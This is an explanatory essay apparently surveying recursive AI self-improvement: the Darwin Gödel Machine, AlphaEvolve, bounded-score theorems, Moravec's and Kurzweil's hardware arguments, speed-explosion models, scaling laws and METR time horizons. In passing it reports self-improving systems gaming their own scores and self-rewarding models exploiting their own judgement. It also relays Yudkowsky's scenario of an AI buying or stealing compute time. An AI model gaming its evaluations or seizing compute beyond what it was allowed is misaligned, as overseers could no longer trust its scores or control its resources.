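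People chose everything that stayed fixed: the model, the tests, the procedure for proposing improvements, and the rules for picking parents and keeping agents. The experiment shows that improvements to a scaffold can help produce further improvements over 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. They say the model limits what this version can do, and suggest letting future agents rewrite the code that trains the model. They did not try this because it was too expensive and complicated.

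### AlphaEvolve and its later results

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves other programs rather than its own code. A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the results. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs each edited program, scores it and stores it in a database. It then shows the models some of the stored programs to use in proposing the next edits.

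Google used it on its own computing:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres. These would otherwise sit idle, for example on machines that had free processors but no free memory.
- A kernel used to train Gemini became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- Another kernel, used to run a large model, became 32% faster.
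- A circuit in Google's AI chips lost some unnecessary parts, although other design software later found the same simplification independently.

The faster training kernel is a real but small case of a model helping to train its successors. A kernel that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its running time. If that shortens training as a whole by 1%, the kernel takes up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would shorten training by only about 5%. By comparison, the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year, or 1% every two and a half days.

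AlphaEvolve also cut the time for optimising the kernel from months of engineering to days of automated experiments. That could matter more than the 1%, because it lets engineers try more ideas. It does not show how much AI speeds up research across whole laboratories.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up from May, reports that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's database Spanner writes to storage. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

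Google and its customers set these goals. Each figure compares one program before and after AlphaEvolve worked on it, and none covers repeated work on the same program, so we can't tell from them whether the gains were levelling off. The figures also come from successes that Google chose to publish.

*Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) shows more clearly how much work people still do. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, for example to detect misuse. The paper reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test errors between a simple probe design and the best possible performance. The researchers first built the environment and did a small run. They then checked the results on measures AlphaEvolve was not optimising, worked out why those lagged, and did a larger run.

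Some researchers have also let a model design the improvement process. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model did this as it worked. The method beat procedures that people had designed in advance when the model was strong, but lost to them when the model was medium-strength. A system may therefore need to be fairly capable before it benefits from more control over its own improvement.

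### Scores with a maximum

If a system keeps raising a score that has a maximum, its gains must eventually shrink. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make this the basis of what they call the stationarity dichotomy. Let $V_0$ be the starting score, on a scale where the maximum is 1, and let $\eta_t$ be the gain in round $t$. The gains can't add up to more than the room that is left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V_0$$

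If the maximum score on a benchmark is 1, a system that starts at 0.2 can gain 0.1 at most eight times, or 0.001 at most 800 times. Gains of any fixed size are limited in the same way, so the gains must tend towards zero. This would be true of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench however clever its agents became, just as it would be for a student taking the same exam every week.

The theorem is about the score, though, and a tiny gain near the top of a percentage scale can still mean ten times as many tasks per failure. But a test with 200 tasks would soon be unable to show such gains, because it could hardly distinguish a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in a million.

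If every gain is larger than some fixed positive amount, the score eventually passes any level. The score can also pass every level when the gains shrink towards zero, so diminishing returns alone do not show that there is a ceiling. For example, if the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum eventually passes any level, though so slowly that after a million rounds it is only about 14.4. This series is a counterexample to the claim by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues that a system whose gains shrink still levels off.

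Some researchers compare an agent that can change its scaffold but not its model to a craftsman who can improve his workshop but not his hands. Suppose an agent is stuck because one of its tests fails at random. If it writes a script that isolates the test, it can check repairs in later rounds that it could not check before. So an agent may make sudden progress even though nobody has changed its model. But the researchers assume that each model has a best result that no scaffold it could build will improve on. If so, the agent will eventually reach a limit that only a change to the model can raise. They have not measured this limit or shown that it exists.

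Running more copies does not help much either. Picking the best answer from several agents reaches the best agent's limit sooner but does not raise it. Letting the agents vote can beat the best single agent if they tend to fail on different tasks. In a test of 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, there were 23 tasks that most of the agents failed, including some that all of them failed.

A system called SEAL writes its own training data and uses it to update its model. Its performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated.

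Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how much agents gained from revising their own work on SWE-bench problems. The average gain in the best score so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell over three rounds of revision:

| Model | First revision | Second revision | Third revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The choice of model mattered more than revision. With the same simple scaffold, Sonnet passed every test on 71–75% of tasks, and Haiku on 29–38%.

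These gains shrink as the theorem predicts, but there are simpler explanations. The agents stopped working on a task once they had solved it, so solved tasks added nothing to later averages, and the tasks that remained were harder. In 401 sessions of real software development with AI, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next. But the same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may just be how people and machines edit code. To separate the explanations, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose keeping the model fixed and giving it new tools one at a time, but they have not run this experiment.

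The theorem does not apply to a score with no maximum, such as the number of requests a program handles per second, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues still expect progress on such a score to level off. They argue, without proof, that a system that keeps optimising against a fixed set of tests will start to fit the peculiarities of those tests, that the remaining improvements will become harder to find, and that the system may discover ways to raise its score without doing the job better.

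A self-improving program's score may keep rising while its ability does not. For example, a program scored on the largest number it has printed could improve its score forever just by counting. A real program's speed also has physical limits, even if the scale used to measure it has no upper limit.

### Changing the tests as well

A system could avoid using up its tests if it also kept making new ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers published that July, would class this as a different kind of self-improvement. The survey uses "bounded self-refinement" for systems that improve against a fixed, external test. In "open-ended recursive self-improvement", the system also changes the standards or methods by which it improves, and the result can't be judged against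 anything fixed outside the system.

The survey sorts the work by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of its examples of agents that rewrite their own code. Automated research includes systems that discover algorithms, such as AlphaEvolve, and systems that propose hypotheses and run experiments. Only 139 of the papers are in that category. By the survey's definitions, both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve are still bounded because people supplied the tests, and nearly all the other work it covers is bounded too. In most of that work, a program scores each change, but people review the outcomes and decide what to use.

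A system that sets its own tests may choose easy ones. Chen and colleagues report that models which reward themselves learn to exploit weaknesses in their own judgement. They also cite earlier work which found that, without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. Researchers have responded by returning to outside checks, such as running the code or verifying the answer with a program. These checks made the systems more reliable but less autonomous.

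A system that is open-ended in the survey's sense would therefore be hard to evaluate even if it worked. Its rising scores would be weak evidence, since it could have changed what they measure. An outsider would need a test that the system had not written. The survey also covers only published research. Chen and colleagues point out that the most advanced work of this kind probably takes place inside the large AI laboratories, where outsiders see only what the companies choose to release.

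## The argument from faster hardware, premise by premise

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code while its model stayed the same. The best-known argument for unlimited AI starts with the hardware instead. Its classic form comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec and from Ray Kurzweil, and it has five premises:

1. The compute that a dollar buys keeps growing exponentially.
2. Cheap computers pass the capacity of the human brain, which many writers put at $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ operations a second.
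3. Software of matching ability follows.
4. More compute then means more intelligence.
5. This continues without limit.

Moravec and Kurzweil argued for the first four premises, but neither defended the fifth as stated, so people who call AI unlimited have to add it themselves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil expects the limits of matter and energy to become an issue "within a couple of centuries".

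### What a dollar buys

Kurzweil compared how much computing speed $1,000 bought across 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, which are the only one of the five that Moore's law covers.

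He explains the pattern by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each stage of a technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into equations. Let $V$ be computing power per dollar and $W$ the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Then

$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

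where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of proportionality. Suppose that easy discoveries come first, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power. Computing power then grows as the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because independent inventions multiply one another's effects, which may be true but doesn't follow from the equations.

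The usual objection is that exponential growth uses up the resources it depends on, as when rabbits reach a new continent. Kurzweil agrees that each individual technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, and that this had already happened at least four times.

The history of chips is the best defence of this view. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, recalls that experienced engineers wrote many articles in the mid-1970s warning that progress in chips would soon end. The smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, and the engineers gave good reasons why they could not shrink much further. Research laboratories already had solutions to most of these problems. Similar warnings came in 1996, at 0.1 micrometres, and progress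 continued after that too.

Compute per dollar kept growing exponentially, but the doublings did not keep getting shorter. Kurzweil's formula, which assumes they would, gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000, and about $10^{15}$ in 2020. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives figures for the V100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI. It did about $10^{14}$ operations a second and cost about $10,000, so $1,000 bought about $10^{13}$, a hundredth of what the formula predicts. Consumer graphics cards did more operations per dollar, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Going from the formula's figure for 2000 to $10^{13}$ takes 12 doublings in 20 years, or one every 20 months.

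### Estimates of the brain's capacity

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it well and robots need to do something similar. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling by size gives $10^{14}$ instructions a second for the whole brain.

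He checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at $3 \times 10^{12}$ instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, whom Deep Blue narrowly beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

Kurzweil multiplied instead: 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The estimates vary with the method and with how much detail it includes:

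| Estimate | Basis | Operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | Switching operations in the brain | $10^{12}$ |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | $10^{13}$ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | $10^{14}$ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Neurons, connections and signals | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed simulation of every connection | $10^{19}$ |
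| Carlsmith, 2020 | Range he finds plausible | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |

Moravec's own estimate rose a hundredfold, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Colleagues thought his lowest estimate was horribly pessimistic when he proposed it. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

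Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much compute would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ are needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. A fast processor also needs memory that can keep it supplied with data, or it sits idle.

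Kurzweil replies that even large errors in the estimate shift his dates by only a few years. A thousandfold error shifts them by ten years if compute per dollar doubles every year, and by nearly 17 if it doubles every 20 months. This is a good reply as long as the growth continues, and the most expensive computers are already fast enough without it. Japan's Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, did about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's plausible range.

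### Whether software follows

Kurzweil grants that enough hardware is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. He expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its design.

Moravec's reason for expecting it was instead that programs had improved whenever researchers got faster machines. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions a second, programs read printed text using detectors that people had designed for parts of letters. At 100 million instructions a second, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

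He also explained why AI had disappointed for so long. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but the machines AI researchers could afford stayed at about a million instructions a second, because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. On his scale, that was barely enough to match an insect. If he was right, those thirty years were weak evidence about what researchers could do with better machines.

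Robin Hanson challenged this in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published. He asked whether, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, we could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec held that computing power was the "pacing factor" under the circumstances of the time. AI companies have since tried something like the first half of Hanson's suggestion by concentrating enormous amounts of compute in a few training runs, and the resulting models are far more capable than earlier ones.

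Chalmers took the opposite view to Moravec in 2010. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. Sixteen years later Moravec's view looks better, though researchers also needed new algorithms.

The main reason is training, which turns compute and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so faster hardware helps to produce the software as well as run it. But training the software also takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture and needed about $10^{19}$, a billion times as many, to train. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, a brain does about $10^{24}$ operations in its first thirty years. A computer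 that only matched the brain's speed would need thirty years to do as many, so a machine that can run human-level software may be far too slow to train it. Developers shorten training by using thousands of chips at once.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998: $10^{14}$ operations a second in home computers before 2030 | On course in 2020, when the price had to fall about tenfold in ten years |
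| Kurzweil, 2001: a supercomputer with $2 \times 10^{16}$ by 2010 | About three years late |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $2 \times 10^{16}$ for $1,000 around 2023 | Missed; $1,000 bought about 2,000 times less in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: computers that read and model text by the 2010s | Roughly right; GPT-2 appeared in 2019 |
| Kurzweil, 2001: software mainly from copying the brain | Wrong so far; developers trained networks on data instead |

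Some other dates were wrong. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, a period that has not yet ended.

Moravec and Kurzweil still forecast AI progress better than many specialists did. Moravec wrote that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at predictions of fully intelligent machines within a few decades and found a few centuries more believable. He compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover the highest peaks, such as hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century. The proofs of 2026 show that the flood now covers theorem proving by a wide margin.

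These successes support the claims about hardware and, less strongly, the claim that software follows. They are not evidence about what happens once machines are far more capable than people.

### Speed and intelligence

Hutter calls a rapid increase in computational resources a speed explosion and argues that it need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines an agent interacting with an environment and asks what happens when one or both speed up.

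If a mind and its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes between them. Suppose a computer simulates a whole town, including its people and weather, and we double the computer's speed. The inhabitants would still have the same thoughts and make the same decisions in the same order. If they had a window onto our world, they would see us slow down. If the computer's speed grew so fast that it reached infinity on a particular date, they could live through an endless future before that date without anyone becoming cleverer.

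If the agent speeds up but its environment does not, it has more time to think about each observation. This usually leads to better decisions, as when a chess player gets more time per move. But the agent also receives less information for each moment of thought. For example, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a doctor still has to wait for the patient to respond to the drug. Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information.

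*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) adds some physical reasons. A camera that takes pictures faster collects less light for each one, so the pictures get darker and noisier. Motors and other moving parts respond slowly compared with a computer. Some calculations are also hard to split up. A thousand processors can add up a long list of numbers much faster than one can, but they can't compute the paths of three bodies that attract one another much faster, because each step depends on the one before.

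If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information for each decision but less time to process it. Hutter's example is a person with very slow colleagues, who would get more done if the colleagues worked faster. There should again be a limit, because an agent with fixed compute can search through only so much information.

More compute produces more intelligence only if the agent's program can use it. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Hutter notes that some eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, but in more realistic cases, usually ones that involve learning, they level off below the best. A bigger computer doesn't help a program that has levelled off, though a better program might. Developers of language models have so far postponed this levelling off by enlarging the network and the training data along with the compute,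 and curves known as scaling laws describe the gains.

### Large inputs and small gains

Even a program that keeps improving with more compute may gain very little from each increase. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) demonstrates this by forecasting a sequence in which each second's value is 1.9 less than the square of the previous one. The sequence is chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting value grow until the forecast is useless. The forecast holds for 49 seconds with an initial error of $10^{-10}$, and for 74 seconds with a measurement a million times as accurate. The error grows about 1.7-fold a second on average, so measuring ten times as accurately extends the forecast by only about four seconds.

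The paper goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Nobody can predict the gusts that will hit an aircraft an hour from now, but an autopilot can correct for each one as it comes. Designing a chip or proving a theorem doesn't depend on forecasting chaotic systems.

The paper's own chess experiment also shows how much small gains can matter. Once the program Stockfish was examining about half a million positions, each further doubling changed its choice of move only about 5% of the time. Yet the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

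Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess to question Good's argument in a 2018 blog post. For over thirty years, the ratings of the best chess programs rose almost linearly while computing power and algorithm quality grew exponentially. If machine design follows the same pattern, a machine's rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time $T$ would then grow roughly as $T \log T$, barely faster than linearly.

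The post admits that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess. The same chess record also looks exponential if we measure progress by the odds of winning instead of rating points. Still, the comparison shows that exponential growth in an input guarantees nothing about the output until someone says how to measure the output.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues from human evolution that returns are larger. If each gain in intelligence had needed exponentially more effort, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use their inventions to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, so farming, science and computers all came from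 roughly the same brain. An AI could buy more hardware for itself, run faster and rewrite its basic algorithms, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

He calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is some evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time evolution produced humans, but not that they stay high far beyond human intelligence. His point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies something an AI could do that no human civilisation has done, though how much the AI would gain is still unknown.

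### When machines do the research

The speed-up argument is meant to avoid the question of returns to intelligence, since it requires machines to be only as good as people at designing computers.

Yudkowsky (1996) put it briefly in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that speed alone would be enough. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of engineers' work, and that software engineers of human ability take over the job. The first doubling takes two years. The engineers now run twice as fast and do the next two years' work in one, then in six months, and so on:

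$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

After ten doublings, the engineers are about a thousand times as fast, and a day and a half of the four years is left. Infinitely many more doublings would fit into that day and a half.

An earlier version relies on numbers of researchers. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets $c$ be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with today's community as 1. A fixed yearly budget $R$ buys more artificial scientists, and $x$ is the compute each dollar buys, starting at 1:

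$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

In the second equation, compute per dollar, $c$, improves at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. The constant $A$ is about 0.17, chosen so that today's community would double compute per dollar every four years. Setting $R = 1$ means that a year's budget, at starting prices, could buy an artificial community as large as the human one. With that budget, $c$ becomes infinite after about four and a half years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth only delays this to about 21 years.

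Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He thought hundredfold growth was very likely within about 11 years of the start of his calculation. His guess about costs was good. He expected hardware that matched a brain to cost about $10,000 by 2025, and on Moravec's estimate the $10,000 chip of 2020 already did.

Both versions assume that making a faster computer takes only thinking, and leave out the work of building factories and making and testing the chips. Suppose that one of the two years in each doubling goes to building factories, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The thinking takes 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4, but the building always takes 1. Successive doublings then take 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 years, approaching 1 year each. Ten doublings take about 12 years and a hundred take about 102. Growth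 is still exponential, at about twice the original pace, instead of explosive.

The same thing happens with any fixed delay, however short, though a short one still allows very fast growth. If factory-building takes one month of the original 24, five years allow 14 doublings, a 16,000-fold increase. If it takes a full year, the increase over five years is only eightfold. Reaching a literal infinity would require the delays to shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite time, for example because faster machines also built factories faster.

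Yudkowsky's 2013 paper answers the factory problem by arguing that an AI might rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. He illustrates the importance of delay with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had produced the same average on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

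This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. The world has a finite stock of chips at any moment, and an AI that controlled them all would depend on better software for further gains until it could build more. The hardware trend was supposed to support the conclusion, but it now provides little of that support. Yudkowsky seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to Chalmers, he has marked his 1996 essay on the singularity "obsolete" and no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

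### Speed and intelligence together

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so either could explode without the other, but he thinks the two explosions would work well together. Suppose that every two years of its own working time, a machine can produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Each step then takes half as much calendar time as the last, and within four calendar years both speed and intelligence pass every finite level.

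In this example, intelligence grows much more slowly than speed. When the machines are a thousand times as fast, they are only 2.6 times as intelligent. Making them a thousand times as intelligent takes 73 generations, by which time they would have to be about $10^{22}$ times as fast.

Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this. Sandberg estimates that current switches are about 100,000 times slower than ordinary matter allows. If speed rose only that much, the machines would reach the limit after 17 generations, when they were about five times as intelligent as at the start. But each later generation would take only about ten minutes, so the thousandfold gain in intelligence would follow within half a day. If every generation also needed a year to build factories, that gain would take about 75 years.

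These numbers depend on the assumption that every generation brings another 10%. Chalmers calls an assumption of this kind the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial in the argument. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, they would compound to only about 21%, and no increase in speed would raise that total.

### Exponential growth and explosions

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays the same, even if the growth is too slow to be called an explosion. Princeton CITP gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest, which takes 70 years to double.

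Kurzweil describes the singularity as a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but an exponential has no such phase. The steep part of the curve is always near the end of the graph, wherever the graph ends. If something doubles every year, a graph from 2000 to 2020 looks flat until about 2015 and then rises sharply. On a graph that runs to 2030, the same curve still looks flat in 2020.

A fast enough exponential could still bring about an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. If machines' abilities doubled every month on a meaningful scale, they would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and people would hardly care that the formula never reaches infinity. But the explosion would then come from the short doubling time, which exponential growth does not require.

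Shrinking doubling times don't guarantee infinite growth in a finite time. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, the doubling time approaches zero, but infinitely many doublings would still take forever because the series has no finite sum. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves in roughly this way. In the speed-up argument, the doubling time halves at every step, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

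### What a trend can show

Suppose a quantity follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve and doubles every year at first. When it reaches 1% of its maximum, it is still within about 1% of a true exponential. The computers on Kurzweil's graph are scattered much more widely than that, so they could not reveal the difference. Less than seven years later, the quantity reaches half its maximum and can never double again.

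No finite record of hardware performance, however long, can prove whether growth has a limit. Any such record has a highest value. One curve can fit the whole record perfectly and never rise above that value afterwards, while another fits it just as well and keeps rising without limit.

Sandberg tried to estimate the limit for computers by fitting S-shaped curves, which must level off, to historical figures for compute per dollar. The median curve left room for a further increase by a factor of about $10^{20}$, and 95% of the curves allowed at least $10^5$, so the data constrain the limit very little. These results are encouraging for anyone who expects computers to improve for decades, but the curves fit the historical data even though all of them have a ceiling.

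Anyone arguing that growth has no limit would need to know what drives it and why that can't run out. Kurzweil's explanation is that a new technology replaces each old one. Four successful replacements are some reason to expect a fifth, but unlimited growth would need improvements that never run out. Kurzweil himself expects the growth of computation to end once our civilisation has saturated the universe with intelligence.

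## What more computing power has bought in measured ability

Moravec and Kurzweil had little data when they argued that more compute would mean more intelligence. Researchers now have a lot, because developers have trained models of many sizes and recorded how well each one does. More compute clearly helps, but how much it seems to help depends on the scale used to measure ability, and much of the improvement came from other things that changed at the same time.

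### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its average error, called the loss, is high when it gives a low probability to what actually comes next. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many models. In a simple form,

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute used in training, and the other letters are constants. $E$ is the irreducible error, which comes from the text itself. If a character in a story tosses a coin, no model can know how it will land. The other term is the reducible error, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

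Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early power law relating language models' error to training compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Its exponent is about 0.05, so ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible error ($10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$). Halving the reducible error takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, which is about a million. If training compute grows 4.4-fold a year, reaching that level takes a little over nine years.

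These returns were small but very regular. Some of the trends held while the input grew by a factor of more than ten million, so a developer could train a few small models and extrapolate from them to predict roughly how well a much larger one would perform. This regularity is the strongest evidence that compute itself improves a model.

Kaplan and colleagues left $E$ out of their formula, so their 11% was a share of the whole loss, although they expected the curve to flatten eventually. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included it in 2022. They also found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their formula was

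$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If a developer divides the compute between the two in the best way, the reducible error falls with an exponent of about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of it, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million.

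The improvement is less dramatic than it sounds, because the reducible error is now a much smaller quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is irreducible. Removing 30% of the remaining 0.25 lowers the total by only about 4%. (Epoch AI later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants.)

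The formula also shows why compute is not enough. If someone trained an infinitely large model on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the term for model size would fall to zero, but the term for data would still be 0.16, about two thirds of the original reducible error. Only more or better text could remove that part.

The loss is only an indirect measure of ability because it averages prediction error over a vast amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with fixing a program or proving a theorem. The average could fall only slightly even if there were a large change in the few predictions that determine whether a proof works.

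### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is closer to what people mean by ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, $p$, on a task that takes a person time $t$:

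$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the agent's results. The agent's 50% horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is one half, which equals $2^{a/b}$.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The agent doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems wouldn't give an agent a thousand-hour horizon, because the problems are separate and a thousand people could do them at once.

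METR first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, cites an estimate that training compute grew three- to fourfold a year over the historical period. So the horizon doubled about as often as training compute did. This looks like a far larger gain from compute than the scaling laws suggest, though algorithms and data were also improving.

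### The same progress on two scales

The table shows a made-up series of models. The second column uses the exponent of 0.05, and the third assumes that the horizon grows in proportion to compute.

| Training compute | Reducible error left | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 89% | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 71% | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 8 working years |

A millionfold increase in compute would halve the error only once, but it would extend a machine's horizon from one-minute errands to projects that take up a large part of a career. If developers increased compute tenfold each year, the horizon would grow exponentially. But each unit of compute would still add the same amount to the horizon, and if compute stopped growing, the horizon would stop growing too. An exponential trend in horizons is therefore not in itself evidence that progress causes further progress.

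Horizons can grow this fast because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the length of task it can finish with 50% probability. But nobody has a reliable formula for calculating a model's rate of fatal mistakes from its loss, so the two columns remain separate observations.

The time horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to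 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They accept that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result means that a doubling in one year may represent much less progress than a doubling in another.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the same problem about scales as Hutter and Ord, and thinks it affects every measure of AI. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, so they can't show whether progress is exponential or "hitting the wall". Researchers can still use data to answer the narrower question of how long a task in METR's suite a future model will complete.

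### The latest horizons

Recent horizons are long but imprecise:

- Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
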